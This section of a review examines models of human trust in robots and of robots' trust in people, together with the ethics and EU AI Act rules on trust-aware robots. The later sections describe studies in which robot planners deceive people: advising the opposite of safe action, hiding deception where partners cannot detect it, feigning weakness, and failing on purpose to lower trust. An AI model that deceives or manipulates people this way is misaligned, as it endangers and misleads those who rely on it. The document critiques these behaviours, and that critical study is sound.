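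Chen and colleagues assumed that people follow this reasoning only roughly. In their formula, if leaving the robot alone has an expected score of *v*, people leave it alone with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*v*)). Someone who gives the robot a 90 per cent chance of success would let it move the glass 86 per cent of the time, while someone who gives it 60 per cent would do so only 14 per cent of the time. For a bottle, the figures are 71 and 65 per cent. People's choices about the glass therefore reveal much more about their trust than their choices about a bottle. But bottles are good for building trust, because even people with little trust in the robot usually let it move a bottle.

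The researchers had 222 people watch videos of the robot online and rate their trust after each object. From these responses, they estimated how trust changes and how it affects people's choices. Using these estimates, the robot planned to move the bottles first, then the can and finally the glass. The researchers compared it with a robot that ignored trust and started with the glass because it was worth the most points.

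In an online test with 201 new participants, people working with the trust-aware robot stepped in 54 per cent less often for the can and 31 per cent less often for the glass. In a laboratory test with 20 people and a real robot, nobody stepped in for the can when the robot was trust-aware, and people stepped in 71 per cent less often for the glass. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly more points in both tests. People still rated their trust, but the robot did not use the ratings.

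These results are good evidence that the order in which the robot moves the objects matters, but weaker evidence that the robot needs to estimate trust. Chen and colleagues did not test a robot that always moved the least risky objects first, which might have done just as well. In the data from the online videos, a formula that included trust predicted people's choices only slightly better than one that ignored it, even though the first had more numbers to adjust.

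Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots either. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early success has a larger effect on trust than a later one. More people stepped in at the beginning with the robot that started with the glass, but those who let it try saw it succeed at a difficult task and gained more trust.

The robot never failed in these tests. Chen and colleagues also ran a computer simulation, with no human participants, in which the robot would break the glass nine times in ten but could fail on purpose with any object. The best plan was for the robot to reach for the can first, to find out how much the person trusted the robot. If the person stepped in, the robot reached for the glass next, expecting them to step in again. If they didn't, it deliberately failed with the bottles to lower their trust before it reached for the glass. This plan scored an average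 of −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a plan designed to maximize trust.

### Two levels of trust in a delivery robot

Mangalindan and colleagues, whose online study tested messages from a delivery robot that had failed, modelled trust as a hidden variable that is either high or low. Their model starts with a 6 per cent probability that trust is high. On simple deliveries, people with high trust always send the robot alone, and people with low trust do so 51 per cent of the time. A success on a simple delivery turns low trust into high trust 21 per cent of the time.

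Suppose a participant begins by sending the robot on a simple delivery. This choice raises the probability that her trust is high from 6 to 11 per cent, and if the delivery succeeds, the probability rises to 30 per cent. After two more successful deliveries like this, it reaches 78 per cent. But if she steers the robot herself on the next simple delivery, the probability falls to zero, because according to the model nobody with high trust would do that.

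This inference is far too confident. She may have steered because she was bored, was curious about the controls, or had worked out that steering earned more points on average. A participant who judged the robot's reliability correctly and steered every time would have calibrated trust, but the model would classify her trust as low. The hidden variable therefore seems closer to reliance, meaning a person's readiness to send the robot, than to trust as an attitude.

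The model also estimates that when people with high trust steer the robot, their trust becomes low 86 per cent of the time. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that this is because steering is unpleasant. Another explanation is that people who steered once often chose to keep steering, which the model could represent only as a loss of trust.

### Carrying trust from one task to another

All of these models represent trust in the robot as a single quantity, but people can trust a robot with one task and not another. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) studied how trust carries over between tasks, in experiments with a robot that did household chores and with a self-driving car in virtual reality. It then introduced models in which trust depends on the task, which predicted trust better than earlier models, both for new tasks and for new people.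 For example, if a nurse has seen a robot carry breakfast trays safely, such a model could estimate how much she would trust it to carry lunch trays or push a wheelchair.

People's beliefs about a robot's intentions also affect whether they rely on it in a new task. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019), 400 people played an online game with a simulated drone. In each round, the drone could go to one of two places, and participants could let it choose or give up some of their points to choose for it. The researchers told half of them that a robot was making the drone's choices and the other half that another player was, but software made the choices for both groups.

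Some of the drones could cope with bad weather much better than others, and some took more risks to find more targets. Participants first searched for targets with their drone for five rounds and saw the result each time. They then decided whether to rely on it for two new tasks, without seeing any results. Mapping required the same ability to fly in bad weather but involved no choice between a safe and a risky place. Fighting fires required a different ability but involved a similar choice.

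Participants who were told they were working with a robot judged its ability and its attitude to risk separately. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings of its ability changed by an average of 0.14 between searching and mapping, and by 0.17 between searching and fighting fires. Their ratings of its willingness to take risks changed more for mapping (0.22) than for fighting fires (0.16). People therefore seem to have carried over whichever judgement was more relevant to the new task. But the differences are small, and some may be because the researchers adapted the questions to each task.

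People who preferred the riskier place relied on the drone more when they thought it was bold, and those who preferred the safer place relied on it more when they thought it was cautious. A combination of trust, ability and intention predicted these decisions better than ratings of overall trust did. For example, a nurse who thinks a delivery cart is very capable but always takes the fastest route might send it with urgent blood samples but not with a tray of full glasses. A cart with only one estimate of her trust cannot predict both decisions.

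Participants who thought they were working with another player reported more trust than those who thought they were working with a robot, but they did not let the drone choose significantly more often. A robot that estimated trust only from people's decisions could not have detected this difference.

### How well the models predict trust

To test the Beta model, Guo and Yang used data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones and looked for threats in the drones' images. An automatic detector that was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable helped them. The participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The researchers gave the model the ratings from the first ten trials and from every tenth trial after that, and had it predict the rest.

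Xu tested OPTIMo on the 21 people who had supervised the drone that followed coastlines and roads. Each person did ten sessions of about a minute. Xu fitted the model to the first five sessions and used it to predict their trust ratings in the other five.

Both tests included Lee and Moray's 1992 formula, which predicts trust from a machine's performance and failures. The table gives the typical difference between predicted and reported trust, on a scale from 0 to 1.

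| | Xu's test | Guo and Yang's test |
|---|---|---|
| Beta model | not included | 0.072 |
| OPTIMo | 0.12 to 0.16 | 0.139 |
| Lee and Moray's formula | 0.14 to 0.32 | 0.101 |

Each new model did best in its own developers' test. Guo and Yang's comparison was unfair to OPTIMo because their data did not include takeovers, which are some of its most useful evidence. In Xu's test, OPTIMo did better when it made one estimate per session (0.12, where lower is better) than when it updated every three seconds (0.16). Lee and Moray's formula came close to OPTIMo only when Xu combined all participants' data and added information about the drone's performance that a working robot would not usually have.

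An average error of 7 points out of 100 is hard to judge without a simple benchmark. Neither test measured the error of a robot that assumes a person's trust has not changed since their last rating. That assumption might work quite well, because most people's trust became stable after the first few trials. The Beta model's error fell to 0.059 when people rated their trust every second trial and rose to 0.085 when they did so every 25th, so a robot that rarely interrupts people for ratings will estimate their trust less accurately.

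Averages also hide the people whom a model fits badly. Guo and Yang call four of their participants "disbelievers" because they reported very low trust almost throughout, and some others "oscillators" because their ratings swung much more than the model predicted. OPTIMo's predictions correlated significantly with the ratings for only 7 of Xu's 21 participants. This would be hard for any model to achieve with five ratings per person, but a simple tally of the times people pressed the buttons for trust gained and lost achieved it for 8.

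Mangalindan and colleagues tested their model less stringently. Its estimates rose with participants' trust ratings on a scale of 1 to 10, but those ratings came from the same people whose choices the researchers had used to build the model. They also averaged the ratings and estimates over three trials at a time. The comparison supports calling the model's hidden variable trust, but it doesn't show how well the model would predict a new person's trust.

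### Why the results may not apply to real workplaces

Heron and Lau point out that much of the research on trust in robots uses simulations, scripted behaviour or hidden human operators. Tests of how well the Beta model, OPTIMo and the model by Mangalindan and colleagues predict trust all used simulations, although Xu also tried a system based on OPTIMo in a real vehicle. Chen and colleagues tested their planner on a physical robot, but with only 20 people, and the robot never failed. Participants in the simulations could lose points or a small bonus, but nobody could get hurt. People who would let a simulated drone fly itself might immediately take control of a real one flying above a crowd. If so, a model fitted in the simulation would classify ordinary caution as low trust.

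Xu's participants were also unusual because they were all robotics researchers, with an average of four years' experience programming mobile robots. Xu chose them because they would probably have realistic expectations of robots. Ward staff might interpret the same failure quite differently, and either way OPTIMo would need new data from each of them.

Real use can also last much longer than an experiment. Guo and Yang's participants completed 100 trials in about an hour, with a robot whose reliability did not change. A nurse might work with a delivery robot for a year, during which its software could improve or its wheels wear out. Because the Beta model keeps adding to its totals, a hundred old successes would still count fully after an update that made the robot worse. The estimate of the nurse's trust could therefore fall much more slowly than her actual trust.

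The Beta model also assumes that each task clearly succeeds or fails and that the person finds out immediately. A nurse might not discover until the end of her shift, if at all, that the robot left a drug in the wrong room. If the robot counts the delivery as a failure straight away, its estimate of her trust will fall before she has any reason to trust it less. If it doesn't detect the mistake, its estimate will stay high after she finds out.

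Finally, participants in these studies were free to take over or do the task themselves, but a nurse whose hospital has no porters may have to send the robot every time, whether or not she trusts it. The robot could ask her to rate her trust, but she may not answer honestly if she suspects that her manager will see the rating.

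## Whether robots should act on what they know of people's trust

The table-clearing robot that moved the bottles before the wine glass is a trust-aware robot, meaning one that acts on its estimate of a person's trust. The argument for building such robots runs as follows:

1. People often trust robots too much or too little.
2. These misjudgements cause harm.
3. A robot that estimates a person's trust can correct them.
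4. Robots should therefore estimate people's trust and act on it.

The evidence for the first premise is good. Students followed a guide robot that had just got lost, and Chen and colleagues saw people stop a robot from moving a wine glass it was able to move.

The second premise needs qualifying, because a misjudgement does harm only if it changes what someone does. If the table-clearing robot succeeds with the glass 99 per cent of the time, someone who expects 80 per cent undertrusts it but will still let it try, because 80 per cent is above the 75 per cent threshold for doing so. If a nurse has to send the robot anyway, lowering her trust in it would only worry her.

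The third premise is the weakest. To correct someone's trust, a robot needs good estimates of that person's trust and of its own ability, and a way to bring that trust into line with its ability. A robot that overestimates its ability would try to talk people out of sensible caution. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the robot changed how often people stepped in but did not significantly change their average trust, so the experiments don't show that a robot can make people's trust more accurate.

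A hospital could also remind every nurse of the robot's record, without having the robot estimate how much each nurse trusts it. The estimates are useful mainly when reminders are a nuisance. Suppose 20 of 100 nurses overtrust a robot at night. Reminding all 100 would give 80 nurses a reminder they don't need. If the robot's estimates correctly pick out 16 of the 20 and wrongly pick out 8 of the others, it gives only 24 reminders, but four nurses who need one don't get it.

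Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without a further claim about what the robot is trying to achieve and how.

### Raising trust, matching it to ability, or getting the task done

A model of trust predicts how a person will react to what the robot does. Designers can use it to raise people's trust, match that trust to the robot's ability, or get the best result on the task whatever people believe.

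When a capable robot works with a person who doubts it, all of these aims lead to similar behaviour, such as starting with the bottles. The robot never failed in Chen and colleagues' experiments with people, so the results can't be used to distinguish between the aims.

Maximizing people's trust and getting the best score require different plans when the robot is bad at something. In Chen and colleagues' simulation of a robot that would break the glass nine times in ten, the plan for maximizing trust was to reach for the glass first. People trust the robot least at the start, so they are most likely to step in then, and they never see it fail. Under the plan for the best score, the robot instead dropped bottles on purpose to lower people's trust. Neither goal rewarded the robot for giving people an accurate idea of what it could do.

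### A planner that gave the opposite advice

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) shows how a robot can go wrong when it considers only the task. In the paper's simulation, a robot and a person search 15 sites for threats. The robot enters each site first, scans it and recommends whether the person should put on protective gear. The gear is heavy and slow to put on, but a threat can injure someone who isn't wearing it.

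The robot predicts the person's trust with the Beta model, which two of the researchers had developed earlier. The more she trusts the robot, the more likely she is to follow its advice. Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about what she does when she doesn't follow it. In the disuse model, she ignores the robot and relies on an earlier, less accurate report about the site. In the reverse psychology model, she does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

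Suppose a person follows a robot's advice about wearing protective gear a third of the time and does the opposite otherwise, and the robot puts the chance of a threat at 90 per cent. With the costs that Guo and colleagues chose for injury and delay, the expected cost is about 60 if she wears the gear and 100 if she doesn't. If the robot recommends the gear, she wears it only a third of the time, and the expected cost is 86. If the robot advises against it, she wears it two thirds of the time, and the expected cost falls to 73. A planner that counts only these costs will therefore advise against the gear, even though it has calculated that she should wear it.

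Wrong advice also lowers her trust, which makes her more likely to do the opposite next time. For this planner, very low trust is about as useful as very high trust, because both make her predictable. Since failures change trust faster than successes do, the planner would even push some people with trust slightly above the midpoint towards distrust. In missions where trust started at 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, it ended at about 0.22.

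Guo and colleagues found two ways to stop this. One was to have the planner use the disuse model, in which a distrustful person ignores the robot. Wrong advice then has no benefit, and it misleads her whenever she does follow it.

The other approach was to keep the reverse psychology model but give the planner a bonus whenever its recommendation turned out to be right, which also raises trust. The bonus was about 30 points at the first site and shrank to almost nothing by the last. In the example above, honest advice at the first site would earn an average bonus of about 27 points and the opposite advice about 3, which more than makes up for the 13 points lost by being honest. With the bonus, the planner gave honest advice in most situations, but at the last site it still gave distrustful people the opposite advice, because the bonus had nearly vanished and there were no later sites where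 trust would help.

The table gives the average score over 10,000 simulated missions for each combination, with an accurate robot and starting trust of 0.33. Scores nearer zero are better.

| | Distrustful person does the opposite | Distrustful person ignores the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Planner expects the opposite, no bonus | −768 | −809 |
| Planner expects the opposite, with bonus | −833 | −763 |
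| Planner expects to be ignored, no bonus | −878 | −711 |

Giving distrustful people opposite advice helps only if they do the opposite of what the robot recommends. Based on the first and last rows, it gives a better average score than planning on the assumption that they will ignore the robot only if more than about 47 per cent of them respond this way. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes use reverse psychology with each other, but their results come from simulated people. A designer who used this planner in a real robot would risk injuries by relying on an untested assumption about how people react.

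### Hiding the deception

Rewarding a robot for keeping people's trust can also teach it to deceive them where they won't notice. In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) simulated a version of the card game Cheat. An opponent lays cards face down and says what they are. A robot, which knows whether the opponent is lying, advises its partner whether to challenge. When the partner's trust is low, she tends to do the opposite of what the robot advises.

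If the opponent is lying and the robot advises a distrustful partner to let the claim pass, she challenges it, the cards are turned over and she sees that the advice was wrong. If the opponent is honest and the robot advises a challenge, she lets the claim pass and the cards stay face down, so she never finds out that the advice was wrong.

Yu and colleagues trained one robot only to win, and another with an extra reward for trust whenever its partner's trust was low. The first successfully used opposite advice 3,484 times when the opponent was lying and 454 times when the opponent was honest. The second did so 192 times when the opponent was lying and 1,468 times when the opponent was honest. The total fell by more than half, but the share used when the opponent was honest, which the partner could not discover, rose from 12 to 88 per cent.

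Yu and colleagues regard this as a good balance between trust and performance. But the robot still deceived its partner, mostly where she could not detect it. The new reward penalized the loss of trust, not the deception itself. The reward didn't even help much with distrustful partners, who made the right call 42 per cent of the time with this robot and 53 per cent with one that gave random advice. No people took part, so the study shows what such a reward can produce, but not how often real partners would be fooled.

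### Taking advantage of good faith

While these robots exploited distrust, Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, studied robots that exploit people's trust that a robot's actions are not meant to influence anyone.

In one example, a person and a robot set a table over two rounds, and each can bring up to two plates per round. Each scores a point for every plate on the table, whoever brought it, and loses points for its own effort. If the person knows how few points the robot loses for carrying plates, the robot brings two in each round and she brings none. She scores 4 and the robot 2.4.

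If she doesn't know, the robot can do better by bringing one plate and then stopping. She takes this as a sign that carrying is hard for it, and brings two plates herself. The robot now scores 2.8, but she scores only 2, and the table has three plates instead of four. The plan came from the robot's goal and its model of how she learns, not from anyone programming it to mislead her.

Losey and Sadigh also tested this on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to help a simulated robot balance a pole on a moving cart. One version of the robot always helped. The other began by unbalancing the pole so that people would do more of the work. They did more, but the pole stayed up for less of the time. On a seven-point scale, they rated the statement that the robot wanted to keep the pole upright at 3.45 for this version and 5.60 for the one that always helped, although both were meant to keep it upright.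 Yet they felt that they understood the two robots about equally well.

Misleading people can sometimes benefit them. In another of Losey and Sadigh's simulations, a robot and a person pushed a table towards a goal, and the robot first pulled it the wrong way to convince the person to take over. Both scored better as a result. Losey and Sadigh suggest that such behaviour could help in rehabilitation, where patients recover less well if a robot does the exercise for them. But a patient can agree to use a robot that holds back its help, and a therapist can explain why it does, so the robot doesn't need to pretend that it has a different goal.

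### Manipulation, surveillance and profit

One way to tell acceptable influence from manipulation is to ask whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. Moving the bottles first would still work, just as new employees often start with easy jobs and don't feel tricked. Advising the opposite would stop working if the person knew, and so would bringing one plate to seem weak.

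This test is not enough by itself, though. A swindler may really repay several small loans before asking for a large one. Likewise, a robot that carries bottles well but breaks glasses could start with the bottles and earn trust it doesn't deserve. The order is acceptable in Chen and colleagues' experiments because the robot could also move the glass.

Disclosure only partly answers the charge of manipulation. For the plate example, Losey and Sadigh also modelled a person who knows that the robot may be trying to influence her. When she had little idea how hard carrying was for the robot, it still got her to carry two plates. She avoided this only when she already had good reason to think that carrying was easy for it. Telling people what the robot can do would therefore protect them more than a notice saying "this robot adapts to your trust".

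Workers have a different reason to object. A robot that estimates a nurse's trust keeps a record of how often she hesitates, takes over or rejects its advice. A manager could use this record to find staff who "resist" automation. Factory workers in Cameron and colleagues' study feared that their employer would use their scores in a similar way. Staff who suspect this may stop taking over when they should, which would make the ward less safe and the estimates less accurate. The hospital could keep the estimates on the robot, delete them after each shift and bar managers from seeing them, but staff would have to trust the hospital to do so.

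Makers have a financial reason to raise people's trust in a robot rather than match it to the robot's reliability. A company that charges for each delivery, for example, earns more when nurses overtrust its robot, at least until something goes wrong. Rewarding the robot for calibration instead, such as by penalizing the squared gap between a person's trust and the robot's success rate, would remove its incentive to raise trust without limit. But this works only if someone independent checks the success rate. If the robot succeeds 80 per cent of the time and its maker enters 95 per cent, a robot that meets its target perfectly will make people overtrust it by 15 percentage points. The reward also doesn't depend on how the robot influences trust, so the robot could still get it by deceiving people.

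The most promising reply is for the robot to show the person its estimate of her trust. A delivery robot's screen might read: "You took over in four of the last five corridors. I get through corridors like these 49 times in 50." A nurse can correct the estimate if she took over because of a burst pipe, and she can ignore the message if she has other reasons. The robot still influences her, but by giving her evidence that she can check. None of the planners described above did this, so these studies don't show whether people would find it useful or just feel watched. In many cases the success rate alone would probably provide most of the benefit, and the robot can display it without estimating her trust.

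### Dropping a bottle on purpose

The robot that drops bottles to lower people's trust is a hard case because it aims to protect a person from a real danger. She trusts the robot too much, and it is about to break a glass.

Dropping the three bottles makes sense under the conditions that Chen and colleagues chose for this simulation. They cut the value of a bottle from 1 point to 0.3, so dropping all three loses 0.9 points, while letting the robot try the glass loses 7.8 points on average. Dropping the bottles is therefore worthwhile if it makes the person more than about 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass herself. If each bottle were still worth 1 point, it would have to make her about 38 percentage points more likely to do so.

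But the drops also make her underestimate how well the robot can carry the bottles. Her trust becomes more accurate for the glass but less accurate for everything else. Chen and colleagues' model has only one number for trust, so it cannot represent this loss of accuracy. If she learns that the drops were deliberate, she can no longer learn anything about the glass from them, and she may wonder which of the robot's later failures are real.

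A plain warning would be better. Chen and colleagues point out that their robot arm could not speak. But a label saying that it breaks nine glasses in ten would be enough. By their formula for how people choose, someone who believed the label would let the robot try the glass less than once in 1,000 times, and the robot could still carry the bottles. Better still, a robot that knows it will probably break the glass could leave it on the table. The simulated robot had to reach for every object, but a designer need not impose that rule on a real one.

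Deliberate errors are easier to defend when people ignore warnings and have agreed to be tested. Many employers tell their staff that they will send fake phishing emails, but not when. A hospital could similarly have its robot occasionally bring a harmless dummy box to see whether nurses still read the labels. This would test the nurses' attention without misrepresenting the robot's reliability, as long as the hospital left these errors out of the robot's record. The hospital would also have to make sure that no dummy box reached a patient.

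### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), has no rule written for trust-aware robots, but several of its rules could apply to them.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, it covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the techniques also lead someone to a decision she would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

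The harm requirement excludes most of the cases above. Carrying two extra plates is not a significant harm, and dropping bottles to save a glass is meant to prevent one. Opposite advice about protective gear could meet the requirement if it was likely to get people hurt. But the Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so it might not cover a real version of Guo and colleagues' mission.

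The Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains. This ban has applied since the same date. According to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), the European Commission's draft guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions. AI systems may therefore infer a writer's mood from text. They may also detect a driver's fatigue, because fatigue is a physical state and not an emotion.

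By this reasoning, a robot may estimate a nurse's trust from how often she takes over, even if it tracks her very closely. A robot that infers from her face or heartbeat that she is nervous would probably break the rule unless it had a medical or safety reason. It is less clear whether the robot would break the rule by inferring only trust, which Lee and See define as an attitude.

If an employer used trust estimates to rate nurses or assign work, the system could count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which brings duties such as human oversight. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that monitor employees or allocate tasks.

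Article 14 is the rule closest to the problem of overtrust. It requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. It doesn't address undertrust, nor does it require makers to measure people's trust or show that it matches what the system can do. A warning in the manual and some training might satisfy the rule even if nurses kept overtrusting the robot.

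The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products generally apply from 2 August 2028, but the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, now places machines under the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add the AI Act's high-risk requirements to that regulation through further legislation called delegated acts. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the practical effect will depend on what those acts contain. Until the Commission adopts them, the maker of a hospital delivery cart cannot know exactly what it will have to do about overreliance.

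## How far a robot should count on a person

Robots depend on people too. A hospital robot may need a porter to carry a tray it can't hold level, or a nurse to tell it where a patient has moved. It also needs people in the corridor to keep walking in roughly the direction they seem to be heading. Artificial trust is the robot's estimate of how far it can count on a person for a given task. This differs from its estimate of how much the person trusts it, since a porter who trusts the robot completely may still drop the tray.

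A robot can use artificial trust to divide tasks, decide whose information to accept, and choose how much room to leave someone. Researchers have built quite different models for these purposes.

### Comparing a person's capability with a task

In *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration*, Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues (2021) rate each task from 0 to 1 by how much of a capability it demands. The robot doesn't know exactly how capable a person is, so it works with a range and treats every value in it as equally likely. Its trust is the probability that the person's capability exceeds what the task demands.

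Suppose a robot estimates that a porter's carrying ability lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and that carrying a full tray requires 0.5. Its trust in her for this task is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.4), or 0.75. Trust would be 1 for a task that required 0.4 or less, and 0 for one that required 0.8 or more. For a stranger, the robot's estimate would range from 0 to 1, so its trust for the tray would be 0.5.

If a task demands several capabilities, the robot multiplies the probabilities that the person meets each demand. This assumes that the capabilities are independent, and trust falls quickly as their number grows. If a person had a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of eight demands, the robot's trust in them would be only 0.43.

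After each task, the robot moves one end of the range. The table shows how different results would change the porter's range and the robot's trust in her for a slightly harder task that demands 0.6.

| Result | New range | Trust for a demand of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Succeeds at 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Fails at 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 |
| Succeeds at 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.60 |
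| Fails at 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Succeeds at 0.3 or fails at 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.50 |

A result inside the range narrows it, and a surprising result widens it. Oddly, the porter gains more trust by succeeding at a moderate task (0.67) than at a very hard one (0.60), although the model assumes that people who manage hard tasks will probably manage easier ones. A single dropped tray also reduces the robot's trust in her for that task from 0.75 to 0. The drop is this large because the version of the model for robots assumes that people always succeed at tasks within their capability and always fail at tasks beyond it. The version for predicting people's trust in robots replaces this sharp boundary with a gradual curve.

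Azevedo-Sa and colleagues also offer a method for robots with a longer record of a person's work. The robot calculates the share of tasks the person completed at each level of demand, then finds the range that best fits those shares. This makes the result less sensitive to single failures, so one dropped tray in twenty would make little difference.

They tested this method only on a simulated person with two fixed capabilities, and the estimates became more accurate as the robot saw more results. Their experiment with real people tested how much people trust a machine. The 284 participants rated how much four driving tasks demanded of a self-driving car's sensors and computers, watched videos of the car attempting three of them, and rated their trust in it for the fourth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error in predicting this trust was 0.196, compared with 0.220 for the model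 by Soh and colleagues and 0.280 for one similar to OPTIMo. This is fair evidence that comparing capabilities with demands helps to predict people's trust in a machine, but it doesn't show that a robot can judge a person well this way.

Someone also has to rate the demand of a full tray at 0.5. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are subjective, and if the rating is wrong, so is every estimate that depends on it.

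### Who should do which task

A robot that trusts a person more than itself for a task should still sometimes do the task. Suppose the porter has a 75 per cent chance of carrying a tray safely and the robot has a 70 per cent chance, while their chances of finding a missing wheelchair are 95 and 50 per cent. Each has time for only one task. They will complete 1.65 tasks on average if she looks for the wheelchair and the robot carries the tray, but 1.25 if they swap. The robot should therefore carry the tray, even though she is slightly better at it.

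Azevedo-Sa and colleagues propose dividing work to get the best expected result over a whole set of tasks. A porter who sees the robot take a tray may think it has judged her clumsy, when it only took the tray so that she could do another task.

### A robot that learns whose advice to follow

When a robot asks a person for information, her honesty matters as well as her knowledge. In *Would a robot trust you?*, Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019) taught the humanoid robot Pepper to tell helpers from tricksters. They adapted an experiment by Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman in which 90 children aged three to five looked for a sticker while an adult pointed either always to the right box or always to the wrong one. Only the five-year-olds distinguished helpers from tricksters.

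In the robot's version, a person put a sticker on one of two marked positions on a table and told Pepper where to look. Pepper recognised people by their faces and followed each person's advice six times, recording whether the sticker was there. It then modelled each person separately as a small network of probabilities linking what the person knew, what they said and what Pepper should do.

When a known trickster pointed to one position, the model assigned a 65 per cent probability to looking in the other, so the robot Pepper looked there. A second version of the program, meant to imitate younger children, assumed that people always say what they believe. It treated the trickster's false advice as an honest mistake and kept following it.

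The task was much easier than judging advice on a ward. The researchers had told each person either to always help or to always mislead. With only two positions, a reliable liar is as useful as a reliable helper, because Pepper can do the opposite of what the liar suggests. If a patient might be in any of ten rooms, a lie would rule out only one.

The successful version also treats a wrong suggestion as a sign that the person knew it was wrong. It would therefore classify a nurse as a trickster if she sent the robot to an empty room because nobody had told her the patient had moved. To allow for honest mistakes, the robot would need some evidence about what she knew, such as whether she had been on the ward that morning.

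Pepper keeps updating its model of each person, but its judgement of someone changes only when their bad advice outnumbers their good advice. Someone who had helped it six times could therefore mislead it six times in a row before it stopped favouring their advice.

Vinanzi and colleagues gave their robot what they call "a firm but changeable prejudice" about strangers. It builds a model of each newcomer from a sample of its memories of other people. In simulations, a robot that had mostly met tricksters tended to distrust the next person it met. A robot that has met many liars has reason to expect more, but this one also gives extra weight to surprising memories and can count one up to three times. If it counted one betrayal three times and nine honest suggestions once each, tricks would make up 25 per cent of its sample instead of 10 per cent.

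### Giving people room when they move unexpectedly

A robot that moves among people has to predict where they will walk. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to detect when those predictions are failing. The paper's robot, a small drone, models a person as heading fairly directly for a known goal. It gives each possible step a probability proportional to *e*^(*βQ*), where *Q* measures how well the step suits that goal. A high *β* puts almost all the probability on the best step, while a *β* of zero makes every step equally likely.

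Fisac and colleagues call *β* the robot's confidence in its own model, while other researchers call it the person's rationality. A woman who suddenly steps sideways is probably acting rationally, and may have seen a puddle of coffee that the robot hasn't.

The drone considers about ten values of *β* and revises their probabilities after each movement it observes. Two values are enough to show how this works. Suppose the robot starts with an even belief in its model and in near-random movement. The woman then takes a step that has a probability of 0.05 under the model and 0.25 under near-random movement. The robot's belief in the model falls to

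0.05/(0.05 + 0.25) = 1/6

A second step like this would reduce the robot's confidence in the model to 1/26. If she instead follows the first odd step with two steps that each have a probability of 0.85 under the model and 0.25 under near-random movement, the robot's confidence rises from 1/6 to about 70 per cent.

The drone rejects any point on its route where the predicted chance of a collision is above 1 per cent. Suppose that at some point this chance is 0.1 per cent if the model is right and 1.5 per cent if the woman is moving almost at random. If the drone assigns equal probability to the two cases, the overall chance is 0.8 per cent, so it can fly through. If the probability it assigns to the model being right falls to 1/6, the overall chance rises to about 1.3 per cent, and the drone has to go round.

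Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to simulated drones. They compared their drone, which adjusted its confidence, with two whose confidence stayed fixed, one high and one low. When people walked straight to a goal the drones knew about, all three did about equally well. When people walked round a coffee spill the drones didn't know about, the adjusting drone kept further away from them and still reached its destination sooner than the others. When people headed for an unknown goal, all three kept a similar distance, but the adjusting drone was several seconds faster.

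The researchers also flew a real drone around a person, but the main comparison used recordings, so nobody could react to the drone by stopping or ducking. The safety guarantee is weaker than it sounds because, to save time, the drone checks the highest risk at any single moment of its route instead of the risk over the whole route, a shortcut that Fisac and colleagues admit is optimistic. If a route had 20 moments with independent risks of 1 per cent each, the total risk would be about 18 per cent. The real total would usually be much lower, because a person's position at one moment largely determines her position at the next, and the drone keeps replanning as it flies.

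When its confidence is low, the drone also allows for more directions of movement, but not for much higher speeds. It predicts that people will stand still or walk at about their recent average speed. A child who suddenly started to run could move faster than even the drone's most cautious prediction allows.

### Simple formulas and simulated people

The 2026 review by Vinanzi and colleagues found that models of artificial trust, in which a robot or similar agent does the trusting, are about as common as models of people's trust in robots. Of the 101 papers reviewed, 50 modelled artificial trust, including 10 that modelled trust in both directions. Forty of the 50 dealt with trust in people and 12 with trust in other robots; two of these dealt with both people and robots.

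Most of the formulas are simple. Across the whole review, 54 papers used only deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input. Many of these are weighted sums of measures such as a person's success rate and speed. Weighted sums are easy to understand, but questionable choices of weights can be hard to notice. Suppose a robot scores porters as 0.7 times their success rate plus 0.3 times their speed, both measured from 0 to 1. A slow, careful porter with a success rate of 0.9 and a speed of 0.2 scores 0.69. A fast, careless one with a success rate of 0.6 and a speed of 1 scores 0.72, so the robot would give the tray to the careless porter.

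Fifty-five of the papers tested their models only in simulation, and 30 used only experiments with real robots. About a quarter used their own model's trust score to measure how well the model worked, which can show that the score behaves as the designers intended but not that it is right. Only two compared their results with other published methods.

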